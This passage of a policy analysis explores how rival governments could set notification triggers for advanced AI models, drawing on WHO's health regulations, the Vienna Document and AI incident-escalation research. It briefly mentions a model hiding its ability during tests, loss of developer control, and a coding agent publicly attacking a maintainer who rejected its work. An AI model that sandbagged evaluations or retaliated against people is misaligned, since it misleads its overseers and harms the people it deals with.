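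The current text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Its Annex 2 sorts events into three groups:

- A government must always notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype.
- If an event involves cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, a viral haemorrhagic fever such as Ebola, or another disease of special national or regional concern, officials must always put it through four questions.
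- Officials must put any other event of potential international concern through the same questions, even if they don't know its cause.

The government must answer four questions: Is the event's impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO.

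The annex justifies its always-notify list with the same test, describing a case of any of the four diseases as unusual or unexpected and possibly serious. In effect, states answered the first two questions for these diseases in advance so officials wouldn't have to argue about them during an outbreak.

The open questions work partly as a relative trigger. To decide whether an event is serious, officials consider whether the number of cases is large "for the given place, time or population". A hundred cases of malaria may be ordinary in one country and alarming in another. Officials usually have to judge what is normal locally without an agreed number. An event can also count as serious when few or no people have fallen ill, so the duty to notify can arise before much harm has occurred. Officials may also count requests for information from foreign governments or the international media towards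 a yes on the fourth question.

As with GPT-6 Astra, the event that starts the notification deadline matters more than the number of hours. The deadline is 24 hours after officials have assessed the event, not after the first patient falls ill. A separate annex requires countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* describes the rule as the combined 72 hours. Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed adding a 48-hour limit on assessment to the notification article itself (WHO, 2023), but the version adopted in 2024 leaves it out. A government that takes a week to assess an event therefore falls short of a capacity requirement, but it can still claim to have met the notification deadline.

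Countries can apply this less rigidly in practice. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, officials notify WHO of a listed disease within 24 hours of confirming it. If they strongly suspect one, they may discuss the case with WHO while waiting for a laboratory result.

Events reported by the United States give some idea of what the open questions add. By December 2011, WHO had posted 24 such events on its secure website. Half involved influenza. The others included botulism, contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill, none of which is on either disease list.

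### How consistently officials answer

Each country has a national focal point, an office that handles these communications with WHO. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (*Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, 2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked 193 focal points to assess ten fictitious events, and 142 answered. Seven experts assessed the same events. An answer counted as correct if at least five of the experts gave it.

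The typical focal point identified four of the five events that the experts considered notifiable, but correctly ruled out only two of the four that the experts would not have notified. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. On the events that most focal points wanted to notify, a median of 80% gave the same answer. The median was 55% on the other four, which is close to an even split.

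Two of the disputed events illustrate the problems of designing a relative trigger. One was a moderate increase in dengue fever. Haustein and colleagues concluded that officials would fully agree on whether it was serious only if someone defined how large an increase had to be. The other was a local outbreak of bacteria resistant to every available antibiotic. Most focal points thought it serious, so the decision depended on whether it was also unusual or unexpected. Resistance had been growing for years, so one could argue that the outbreak was expected, although outbreaks like it were still rare. A government could similarly argue that almost any advance in AI was expected.

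The officials also did not always follow the two-answer rule. About 64% of them broke it at least once, and they broke it in 15% of all assessments. If they had applied the rule strictly, they would have sent more false alarms without catching significantly more of the notifiable events. But this discretion also lets a government withhold a notice because it would be embarrassing.

In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) tested the questions on 175 real events, which are longer and messier than fictitious ones. An investigator answered the questions using only information available when each event occurred. Three experts, who didn't know the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

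| | Of international concern | Not of international concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification required | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| No notification required | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The questions missed only two of the 46 important events, but almost two thirds of the notices would have been false alarms. The real share would probably be lower, because officials would dismiss many minor events before reaching the questions. The investigator's answers matched the experts' later judgement 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions, 81% on international spread, 58% on whether the event was unusual, and just under 50% (about chance level) on whether it was serious. The questions still caught nearly all the important events because an event needs only two yes answers to trigger a notice, and officials can easily say yes.

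Edelstein and colleagues considered this an acceptable trade-off while few notices were being sent, since a missed epidemic does far more harm than an unnecessary message. They suggested defining "serious" and "unusual" more tightly if the number of notices grew. Similarly, half of the 133 focal points surveyed in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) thought numerical thresholds for particular diseases would make the questions easier to use.

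The same survey suggests that clearance requirements and fear of the consequences may hinder notification more than the questions themselves do. Although 89% of respondents found the 24-hour deadline reasonable, 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. Asked about contacting WHO early, 28% worried about unnecessary media attention, 25% about alarming their own government and 18% about trade or travel restrictions. In a later survey, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, only 5% said their country had ever decided against notifying a potential emergency. That figure is best read as a minimum, because few officials would volunteer such an answer. One respondent gave the reason for not notifying as "maybe fear of its impact".

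### The first COVID-19 reports

On 31 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan, China, published a notice about 27 patients with viral pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them seriously ill. The four questions covered the outbreak from the start, but COVID-19 could not have been on the always-notify list because nobody knew the disease existed. A laboratory test on 30 December had pointed to SARS, which is on the list, but the virus it had detected was a new, related one.

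| Question | What officials knew on 31 December | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | seven of 27 patients seriously ill | yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | a cluster of cases with no known cause | yes |
| Risk of international spread? | no proof that it passed between people, but a city with an international airport | arguable |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | links to a food market, and memories of SARS | arguable |

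The first two answers were enough to require notification. Annex 2 gives an unknown agent as an example of an unusual event, so China could hardly have argued that the cluster was ordinary. A rule that covered only listed diseases would have imposed no duty to notify until someone identified the virus and added it to the list.

The first warning came from WHO's office in China, which found the notice on the Wuhan commission's website, rather than from the duty to notify. On 1 January, WHO asked the Chinese government to verify the notice. The regulations give a government 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information is available. China provided information on 3 January. A Wuhan doctor had alerted local officials by 27 December, so if the 72 hours had started then, WHO should have heard by 30 December.

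The more damaging delays came after the first notice, when a government must keep sending WHO timely and detailed information, including laboratory results and the conditions that affect the spread. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome in the first days of January, but no one made a sequence public until 11 January, when a team of scientists released one on their own. China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. By then Thailand had found a case in a traveller from Wuhan. Better questions in Annex 2 would not have prevented these delays, because Annex 2 covers only whether to send the first notice.

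In amendments adopted in 2024, states tried to close one gap by naming clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause as events that must go through the four questions. These clusters aren't on the always-notify list, so officials still have to judge them. The amendments also provide that if a government refuses to work with WHO on an assessment and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries. The earlier wording was "may".

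### Counting troops

The Vienna Document was originally meant to make a surprise attack harder to prepare. According to the OSCE, it aimed to provide early warning, increase openness and limit unusual military activity. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 required notice of exercises with at least 25,000 troops. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and required 42 days' notice. The Vienna Document later lowered the threshold again.

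According to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012), a government must notify the others in advance of any military activity involving at least 9,000 troops, and must let them observe it at 13,000. The measure called for lower thresholds, which states have not agreed to, because in modern warfare a smaller force can do what once took a much larger one. Even troop numbers therefore become outdated as a measure of danger, though far more slowly than scores on an AI test.

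The thresholds have two large gaps. They apply to troops taking part in one activity under a single operational command, so two exercises of 8,000 troops under separate commands require no notice. And if a government orders an exercise without warning the troops involved, it doesn't have to notify other governments until the exercise starts, or invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

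The Zapad 2017 exercise, held jointly by Russia and Belarus in September 2017, showed how much depends on the troop count. The two governments declared 12,700 troops, well above the level for notification but 300 below the level for mandatory observation. Germany's defence minister said beforehand that more than 100,000 would take part, and some later estimates were nearer 40,000.

The disagreement was partly about which drills belonged to the exercise. Russian forces held other drills at about the same time, but Russia treated them as separate, so its declared figure may have been accurate by its own definition. AI developers could similarly split a gain among several releases. Belarus invited observers from some neighbouring countries, but it did so voluntarily, so the hosts decided what the observers saw.

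### Asking about unusual activity

The Vienna Document also has a procedure that doesn't depend on numbers. States agree to consult each other about "unusual and unscheduled activities of their military forces outside their normal peacetime locations", in the wording of the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). The activity must be militarily significant, and another state must have a security concern about it. A worried government asks for an explanation, and the other has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the first government can call a meeting with the other, again within 48 hours, and then a meeting of all OSCE states.

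This is a relative trigger with an unusually clear baseline, because states exchange annual calendars of their planned exercises and everyone can check whether an activity was scheduled. It also differs from the health regulations in who starts the process.

| | International Health Regulations | Vienna Document |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | a case of one of four diseases | 9,000 troops for notice, 13,000 for observers |
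| Open rule | two yes answers out of four | another state's concern about unusual activity |
| Who starts the open procedure | usually the state where the event occurs, but WHO can ask | the worried state |
| Time limit under the open rule | 24 hours after assessment, or after a request from WHO | 48 hours after the request |

Ukraine used the procedure in April 2021, when Russia was massing troops near its border and in occupied Crimea. Russia denied doing anything unusual and did not attend the meeting Ukraine then called. Later that month, Russia described the build-up as an inspection of combat readiness and announced that the troops would return to their bases.

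On 11 February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia again, and Russia did not reply within the 48 hours allowed. Ukraine then requested a meeting, which Russia did not attend, and the matter went to all the OSCE states. At their meeting on 18 February, six days before Russia invaded, the American ambassador estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in or near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 at the end of January.

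The troop thresholds had been no more useful. Russia said that its joint exercise with Belarus that February stayed below them, but NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops there. The whole build-up was more than ten times the threshold for observation, but Russia did not declare it as a single exercise.

The request procedure let Ukraine put Russia's refusal on record before every OSCE member within a week, and it gave Russia several chances to offer an innocent explanation, which Russia passed up. But governments already knew about the build-up from satellite images and intelligence. The procedure was designed to clear up misunderstandings between states that didn't want war, and it couldn't force a state that was planning one to reply.

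### What transfers to AI

Outside evidence is the hardest part of these regimes to reproduce for AI. Satellites can photograph tanks, and an infected traveller can turn up in another country's hospital. Under the health regulations, that country should then tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. Counts of troops and patients can still be wrong or dishonest, as Zapad and the early weeks of COVID-19 showed, but a government that hides them risks being exposed by someone else. Evidence of an unreleased AI model's capability comes from tests that the notifying state or its companies control. Nobody abroad can see a jump in a private test score, and it gives inspectors nothing physical to weigh, as the IAEA does with plutonium.

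This matters most for the right to ask about unusual activity, because a government has to notice something before it can ask. With AI, it might notice an intrusion by an agent, a leaked document or a surprising result from a public model. A laboratory that keeps its best model secret may give no such sign. If a government does ask and the other refuses to answer, the refusal is harder to interpret than Russia's was in February 2022, when other countries could compare its silence with satellite images. The silent government may be hiding a danger, or only a commercial or military lead.

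In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that states should use the Vienna Document as a model for confidence-building measures that make military uses of AI more transparent and predictable. The document's request procedure, with its short deadline and fixed sequence of meetings, seems worth copying. A state can invoke it by stating a concern, without an agreed test or proof of danger. It would work best after a visible incident, when the other government has a good reason to show that it did not intend an attack.

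The always-notify list transfers more easily, provided people can recognise the listed events without measuring capability. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the list as the precedent for part of an eight-step test for AI incidents. Under this test, three kinds of event go straight to international escalation, even if nobody has yet been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. A confirmed theft of weights, like a confirmed case of smallpox, leaves little to judge. Loss of control is less clear-cut and would need a definition about as careful as WHO's case definitions.

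When Gomez and colleagues tried the full test on ten incidents, it escalated five, gave two a lower-level alert and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. It worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which the role of AI was clear, but less reliably for harms that build up from many small events. For harms that never stop, such as psychological harm among a chatbot's users, they found that an ordinary trigger would fire either permanently or never. They suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate or severity instead. The health regulations similarly require local officials to be able to detect disease "above expected levels" for the time and place. But epidemiologists have years of case counts to set those levels, while AI companies don't yet classify these harms in the same way.

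The health regulations also rely on an intermediary. WHO generally doesn't share a notification with other countries until it has determined that there is an emergency, confirmed international spread or found another listed reason to share it. A government can therefore report an uncertain event without immediately telling its rivals. As far as either government has said, the channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has no intermediary, so every tentative notice would go straight to the main competitor. Health officials already hesitate to report because they fear headlines and trade restrictions. Officials deciding whether to report a new AI model would also have to worry about prompting the other side to speed up its own work.

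WHO can tolerate two unnecessary notices out of three partly because a notice mainly starts a conversation. The same rate would be harder to accept for AI if each notice disclosed secret test results, since the sender would be revealing them even in false alarms.

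## Ways to combine the triggers in one notification rule

The health regulations and the Vienna Document each pair a fixed rule with an open one. Governments drafting an AI agreement could join a fixed-level trigger to a step trigger in at least five ways:

- Either trigger is enough for a notice.
- A notice is due only if both triggers fire.
- A step opens a full test, and a notice is due only if that test puts the model at or above the fixed level.
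- A step leads to a consultation, and a crossing of the fixed level leads to an emergency notice.
- The step a developer may take without a notice shrinks as its models approach the fixed level.

### Either trigger or both

Suppose each trigger fires for 10% of harmless models and misses 30% of dangerous ones, and the two triggers err independently. If either trigger is enough to require a notification, neither fires for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmless models, and the other 19% cause false alarms. A dangerous model goes unreported only when both triggers miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time.

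If the rule requires both triggers, the false alarm rate falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But both triggers catch a dangerous model only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so the rule misses 51% of dangerous models.

How the two rules compare depends on how rare dangerous models are. Suppose two of every 40 new models a year are dangerous. The "either" rule catches 1.8 of them on average and produces about seven false alarms, so roughly one notice in five concerns a dangerous model. The "both" rule catches one and produces a false alarm every two or three years. Switching from "both" to "either" therefore adds about eight false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught. That is well worth accepting if a notice is a short message, but probably unacceptable if it halts a training run.

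*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends combining three triggers, any one of which would be enough, for a hypothetical US government project to build advanced AI. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever effective compute had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that using all three makes the leadership more likely to find a threat in time. The rule applies within one organisation, though, where a false alarm reveals nothing to a rival.

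### When the errors go together

Doctors use the same arithmetic when they combine two tests for a disease. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that the medical literature commonly assumes that the tests' errors are independent because this simplifies the mathematics, although real results may be correlated.

In an AI agreement, the fixed-level and sudden-change triggers would almost certainly tend to miss the same cases, because both might use the same score. If testers fail to get a model's best performance, its score is too low to reach the fixed level and also too low to count as a large step. The same would happen if a model hid its ability. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second catches fewer of the cases that the first one missed.

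With correlated errors, the chance that both triggers miss a danger is

miss₁ × miss₂ + c

where c is the covariance, a measure of how far the errors go together. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives its upper limit, which is 0.21 for misses in this example and 0.09 for false alarms. The paper uses the midpoint between zero and the limit to represent moderate dependence.

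| Dependence between errors | Either: false alarms | Either: misses | Both: false alarms | Both: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 9% | 1% | 51% |
| Moderate | 14.5% | 19.5% | 5.5% | 40.5% |
| Maximum | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

If the two triggers are fully dependent, they always agree, and the parties need only one. The parties could reduce the dependence by having different teams run different tests, such as a simulated network attack for the fixed level and a general index for sudden changes.

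Two triggers can also make opposite errors, so that one catches what the other misses. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the extreme case, in which two tests always disagree, so a rule that requires either one catches every case and a rule that requires both catches none. Fixed-level and step triggers are somewhat like this by design, since a slow climb sets off only the fixed-level trigger and a jump below the fixed level sets off only the step trigger. Among real models since 2023, none both reached 160 on the Epoch index and beat the previous record by five points, so a rule requiring both would never have fired with a moving baseline. With an anchored baseline, it would have fired for GPT-5.5 Pro, but so would the fixed level alone, because capability had risen more than five points above the baseline long before it reached 160.

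### A change that opens a full test

Fully testing a model is expensive, so a cheap measurement of change can be used to choose which models need a full test. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tropical diseases, describes the same practice in HIV testing. People first take a very sensitive test, and only those who test positive take a second, more specific one, which can cost more because fewer people need it.

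Anthropic's 4x gate worked like this inside one company. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, has a similar arrangement. Its scalable tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen beforehand to show that a model may have reached a danger level.

A notice requires a positive result at both stages, so errors combine as they do under the both rule. If each stage missed 30% of dangerous models, about half would still go unreported. The advantage is that the parties can tune the stages separately. For example, the first stage might miss only 5% of dangerous models but flag 40% of harmless ones, and a careful full test might then miss 10% of the dangerous models it receives and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. Together, the stages would miss about 15% of dangerous models and wrongly report 2% of harmless ones. Developers would have to run the full test on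 40% of their harmless models, but few of those would be reported to the other government.

A smaller first-stage step triggers more tests, while a larger one allows more growth between tests. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that the companies' frameworks called for new tests after effective compute grew twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. If effective compute rose 32-fold in twofold steps, OpenAI's threshold would trigger five tests, while a sixfold threshold with an anchored baseline would trigger only one.

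This design also leaves the other government uninformed while the test is running, and the result may not settle whether the threshold has been crossed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that disagreement over this can block joint action. It notes that no one can reliably confirm when the thresholds companies have published are crossed.

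### Consultation for a change, emergency notice for a crossing

A rule with two kinds of notice sends messages as often as an "either" rule, but most of the extra messages impose only a light duty. With the same independent errors as before, a dangerous model leads to an emergency notice 70% of the time, a consultation alone 21%, and nothing 9%. A harmless model leads to a false emergency notice 10% of the time and an unnecessary consultation another 9%.

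Since a consultation is only for deciding whether a jump matters, governments could make the step trigger quite sensitive but require stronger evidence for an emergency notice.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also wants separate channels for formal incident reports and for weaker warning signs. It argues that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early signals voluntarily. Its members would have to file the mandatory reports, so they have an interest in narrow triggers. But the argument also applies to some extent between governments, because officials who expect every odd result to set off an emergency response will stop mentioning such results.

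The two channels need different speeds. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an ordinary written report for scheduled updates and a priority system for unexpected dangers. The priority system would be modelled on CRITIC, the network that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

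The weak point of a two-channel rule is that a government can send the milder message when it is required to send the stronger one. For example, it could open a consultation about a "notable gain" in a model that has crossed the danger level, then spend weeks discussing it. The emergency deadline should therefore run even if a consultation is already under way.

### A step that shrinks near the line

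A 15-point gain matters less at a score of 20 than at 60, if the danger level is 70. The parties could set the permitted step as a share of the distance left:

permitted step = 0.3 × (line − anchor)

The permitted step is 15 points when the anchor is at 20, 9.6 points at 38, and 5.4 points at 52. At a constant pace, distance is proportional to time, so a notice goes out each time 30% of the remaining time has passed.

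The formula needs a minimum step, because otherwise the permitted step shrinks towards zero and ordinary measurement error can set off the trigger. In the earlier example, the difference between two scores had a margin of about 5.7 points, so six points would be a reasonable minimum. The rule still needs a fixed-level trigger for when a score crosses the danger level. Like the time-left formula, this design also depends on an agreed danger level, so it can't cover a skill such as persuasion, which has none.

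The invented record of models A to H shows how the five designs differ. All five use a fixed level of 70 and an anchored baseline, with a step of 15 points except in the last row.

| Design | Early notices | Notice of the crossing at H (month 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Either trigger | C, F | yes |
| Both triggers | none | yes |
| Change opens a full test | none | no |
| Consultation, then emergency notice | C, F (consultations) | yes |
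| Shrinking step, minimum six points | C, E, F, G | yes |

The full-test design misses H because the tests of C and F each reset the anchor. H is only 12 points above F, so it doesn't trigger a test. If the anchor were reset only by a notice, the company would have to run a full test on every model from C onwards and would catch H.

The shrinking step gives the most warning, with three notices in the 32 months before the crossing. It also sends twice as many early notices as the either rule. Two-channel rules seem the better starting point for rival governments, because they don't need a danger level in every field and don't make every jump an emergency. The parties could later add a shrinking step to the consultation channel in fields where they agree on a level.

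### Reporting levels below the danger level

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the level for reporting a capability should be well below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, because harm can occur during training or internal use, new abilities can surprise even the developers, and progress can come in jumps.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise advises setting thresholds at "substantial" risk, before it becomes "severe", and suggests halfway to human expert level as a possible threshold. If a model's margin of error overlaps the threshold, developers should test a larger sample to find out which side the model is on.

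The idea also has support in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model near a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. Negotiators from both countries could therefore start from a structure their own experts have already proposed.

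None of these sources derives the width of the margin, but the time a government needs is a sensible basis for it:

margin = pace × preparation time + measurement error

In the earlier example, the danger level was 100, capability rose by 10 points a year and hospitals needed two years. With a measurement error of four points, the margin is 24 points and the reporting level is 76. If the pace triples, models cover those 24 points in less than ten months. A single jump from 70 to 101 leaves no time. A margin works well for a slow climb but can't replace the step trigger, because it gives poor protection against a sudden rise.

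The danger level may also change. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects developers to revise capability thresholds repeatedly, partly because society adapts to new capabilities. If the agreement defines the reporting level as a distance from the danger level, revising the danger level automatically moves the reporting level too.

### An escalation test for incidents

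A capability trigger does not cover an accident with an ordinary model, so a complete rule also needs a test for incidents. The most developed one is in Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, a longer version of the paper on stress-testing whose three always-escalate events resemble WHO's disease list. They started from 27 candidate criteria and kept eight, which an official goes through in order:

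1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? If not, discard it.
2. Is the system in an excluded field, such as the military? (The framework itself proposes no exclusions.)
3. Did AI give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone take a dangerous model's weights, or has the developer lost control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
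5. Has the harm in any category reached the fourth of five levels, "severe"? If so, escalate.
6. Has the harm reached a second country, or does stopping its spread require action abroad? If so, escalate.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
8. Was there a near miss that could have been severe and could recur in other systems? If so, send an alert; otherwise discard the incident.

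Escalation mobilises an international response, while an alert only shares information or offers support. Once an incident passes the first two filters, any one of several triggers can satisfy the rule, so each can catch what an earlier one missed. Gomez and colleagues tried the rule on ten incidents.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | escalate |
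| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of people without consent, some of them children | escalate |
| Large numbers of chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI-generated news | escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted false stories for AI developers to collect as training data | escalate |
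| Researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | alert |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | discard |

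The Grok images show why it helps to have several triggers. They met none of the conditions for immediate escalation, but a later step caught them. The paper gives two accounts of which step it was. According to one passage, the images were caught because the combined harm was severe, but according to another, the harm fell short of "severe" in every category and they were caught because it spread across borders.

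The initial filters work like a rule that requires both triggers, and they cause some incidents to be missed. The framework proposes no exclusions, but the test excluded military systems and so discarded what would have been the most severe of the ten cases. If the United States and China used that exclusion, it would also remove the mistaken chatbot report about a Chinese cargo ship, which is close to the kind of event an incident channel is for.

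Ten incidents, chosen to cover difficult types, can't provide error rates. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that other assessors might judge the same cases differently.

### Grouping small incidents and watching the rate

The fourth criterion does for incidents what an anchored total does for capability. Each Grok image might rate only two or three on the severity scale, but users were making about 6,700 an hour at the peak. Officials would group incidents by three kinds of shared cause, each with its own time window:

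| Shared cause | Example | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | the same model or training data | about 30 days |
| Contextual | the same kind of use, such as companion chatbots | about 60 days |
| Capability | the same behaviour in different models | about 90 days |

The time windows prevent unrelated events from being counted together, but they also miss harm that builds up slowly. Incidents with the same technical cause that occur every six weeks would never count together. Investigators linked the parts of the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, and the framework has no way to reopen an expired window. EU rules for computer failures at financial firms use a six-month window, which would be safer for an international rule. A single company can usually recognise only the technical kind of link, since the other two require reports from several companies.

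For ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud. Banks accept some fraud as normal and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Companies would agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and then set the change in rate or severity that requires a report.

OpenAI, for example, reported that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis or mania. With a tolerance of one and a half times that rate, a report would be due when the share reached 0.105%, or about 750,000 people. The baseline would also have to stay fixed. If it were updated every year, a rate that rose by a fifth each year would never exceed the tolerance. Nobody has agreed on the numbers. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado list both the acceptable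 baselines and the change that should trigger escalation as work still to do.

### What a notice tells a rival

When a country sends notice that a model has crossed a level of 70, the recipient learns that the sender has a model scoring at least 70. If the recipient trusts the rule, it can also infer from the lack of earlier notices that every model in the sender's country scored below 70 until that day.

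A step notice mainly reveals how fast the sender is progressing. Under a 4x trigger with an anchored baseline, two notices six months apart mean that effective compute at least quadrupled, doubling every three months or less on average. The notice also has to identify the baseline model, which the recipient can test if it later becomes public. A shrinking step reveals the most, because anyone who knows the formula and the danger level can calculate the sender's approximate position from the size of the step.

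How much harm this does depends on how the recipient reacts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. Participants' position in a simplified race and their rivals' behaviour influenced whether they chose unsafe development, but their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict those choices. However, the participants were individuals playing a game, and a government has advisers, laws and much more to lose.

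*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports that, in earlier models of technology races, revealing capabilities publicly reduces risk except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory. The effect of a notification therefore depends on whether the leaders of the two countries believe they are in such a race. If they do, a notice that one side is ahead could make the other less careful.

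The information in a notice also stays secret for only a limited time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay, when it deploys them. If a model will go on sale next month, a notice about it gives up one month of secrecy. Much more secrecy is lost if the developer intends to keep the model private, but these are the models the other government most needs to be warned about.

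### Coarse bands and a neutral body

Even friendly governments hesitate to share test results early. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, advises the British and American AI institutes to withhold pre-deployment test results from their international network by default until the model is released. Leaked results could point competitors towards research they hadn't thought promising. She considers incident definitions and evaluation standards low-risk to share. Two rivals could start with those, which they would need for any joint trigger.

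Thurnherr adds that the level of detail matters, which is a reason to report coarse bands. Instead of a score of 58, a government could report a band from 55 to 69. But if a notice is due within 72 hours of a model entering the band, and models improve in small steps, the notice reveals that the score is probably 55 or 56. Reporting on a fixed date every few months would hide this but delay the warning. Bands can also hide a jump, since a model could gain 14 points without leaving the band. The rule should therefore base steps on exact scores and use bands only in the message.

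A neutral body could hold the exact scores, apply the rule and tell the other government only which trigger had fired. Existing proposals offer a partial model. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a clearing house that would receive evidence of AI capabilities useful for both defence and harm, and help developers and US agencies share it early. The Federation of American Scientists published a plan for Congress to fund such an office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Both bodies would be national, so they would help a government learn what its own companies have built, but a rival government would not trust them to decide whether a notice was due.

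An international body would face harder problems. Holding both countries' most sensitive scores in one place would make it an obvious target for spies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that a state that believes it is leading may refuse to cooperate if doing so could help its rival catch up, as a leak would. The body would also depend on the scores governments gave it, unless its own staff could run the tests.

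The body could limit the damage from a leak by holding only scores on a joint test, and no information about how developers had achieved them. The scores would be enough to apply a step trigger but not to establish the cause of a jump, so the governments would still have to discuss the cause themselves.

### An illustrative rule

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses two channels, a reporting level and an anchored baseline, and applies to a joint test of hacking skill scored out of 100. The danger level is 70, and each score has a margin of error of four points.

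1. Developers test every version of a model that anyone can use, inside or outside the company, at least once every two months.
2. A score of 66 or more requires an emergency notice within 72 hours, because the margin of error then includes 70.
3. A consultation is due within 14 days when a country's best score first reaches 55, or when it is at least 15 points above the anchor.
4. The anchor is the score behind that country's last notice or consultation. Nothing else resets it.
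5. A neutral body holds the scores. It tells the other government which rule applied and whether the score is below 35, from 35 to 54, from 55 to 65, or higher.
6. Every six months, the body confirms each country's current band, even if no trigger has fired.

| Test case | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow climb | starts at 30, rises five points every six months | consultations in months 18 and 30, emergency notice in month 48 |
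| Jump below the line | from 30 to 50 in one model | consultation within 14 days |
| Jump across the line | from 45 to 75 in one model | emergency notice within 72 hours |

In the slow climb, the anchored step triggers the first consultation at a score of 45, and the reporting level triggers the second at 55. The second comes 18 months before the emergency notice. A fixed level alone would not have triggered a consultation or notice until month 48.

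After the jump to 50, the governments can discuss what caused it. The anchor also moves to 50, so a further rise to 55 triggers another consultation.

The earlier scores give no warning of the jump across the line. In the worst case, people inside the company have been using the new model for almost two months before it is tested. More frequent testing would shorten that delay.

The rule would still miss some jumps. If the anchor is at 40 and a new model scores 54, the gain is one point short of the step and the score is one point short of the reporting level. The band doesn't change either, so the six-monthly confirmation wouldn't reveal the jump. A ten-point step would catch it, but would raise the number of consultations during the slow climb from two to four.
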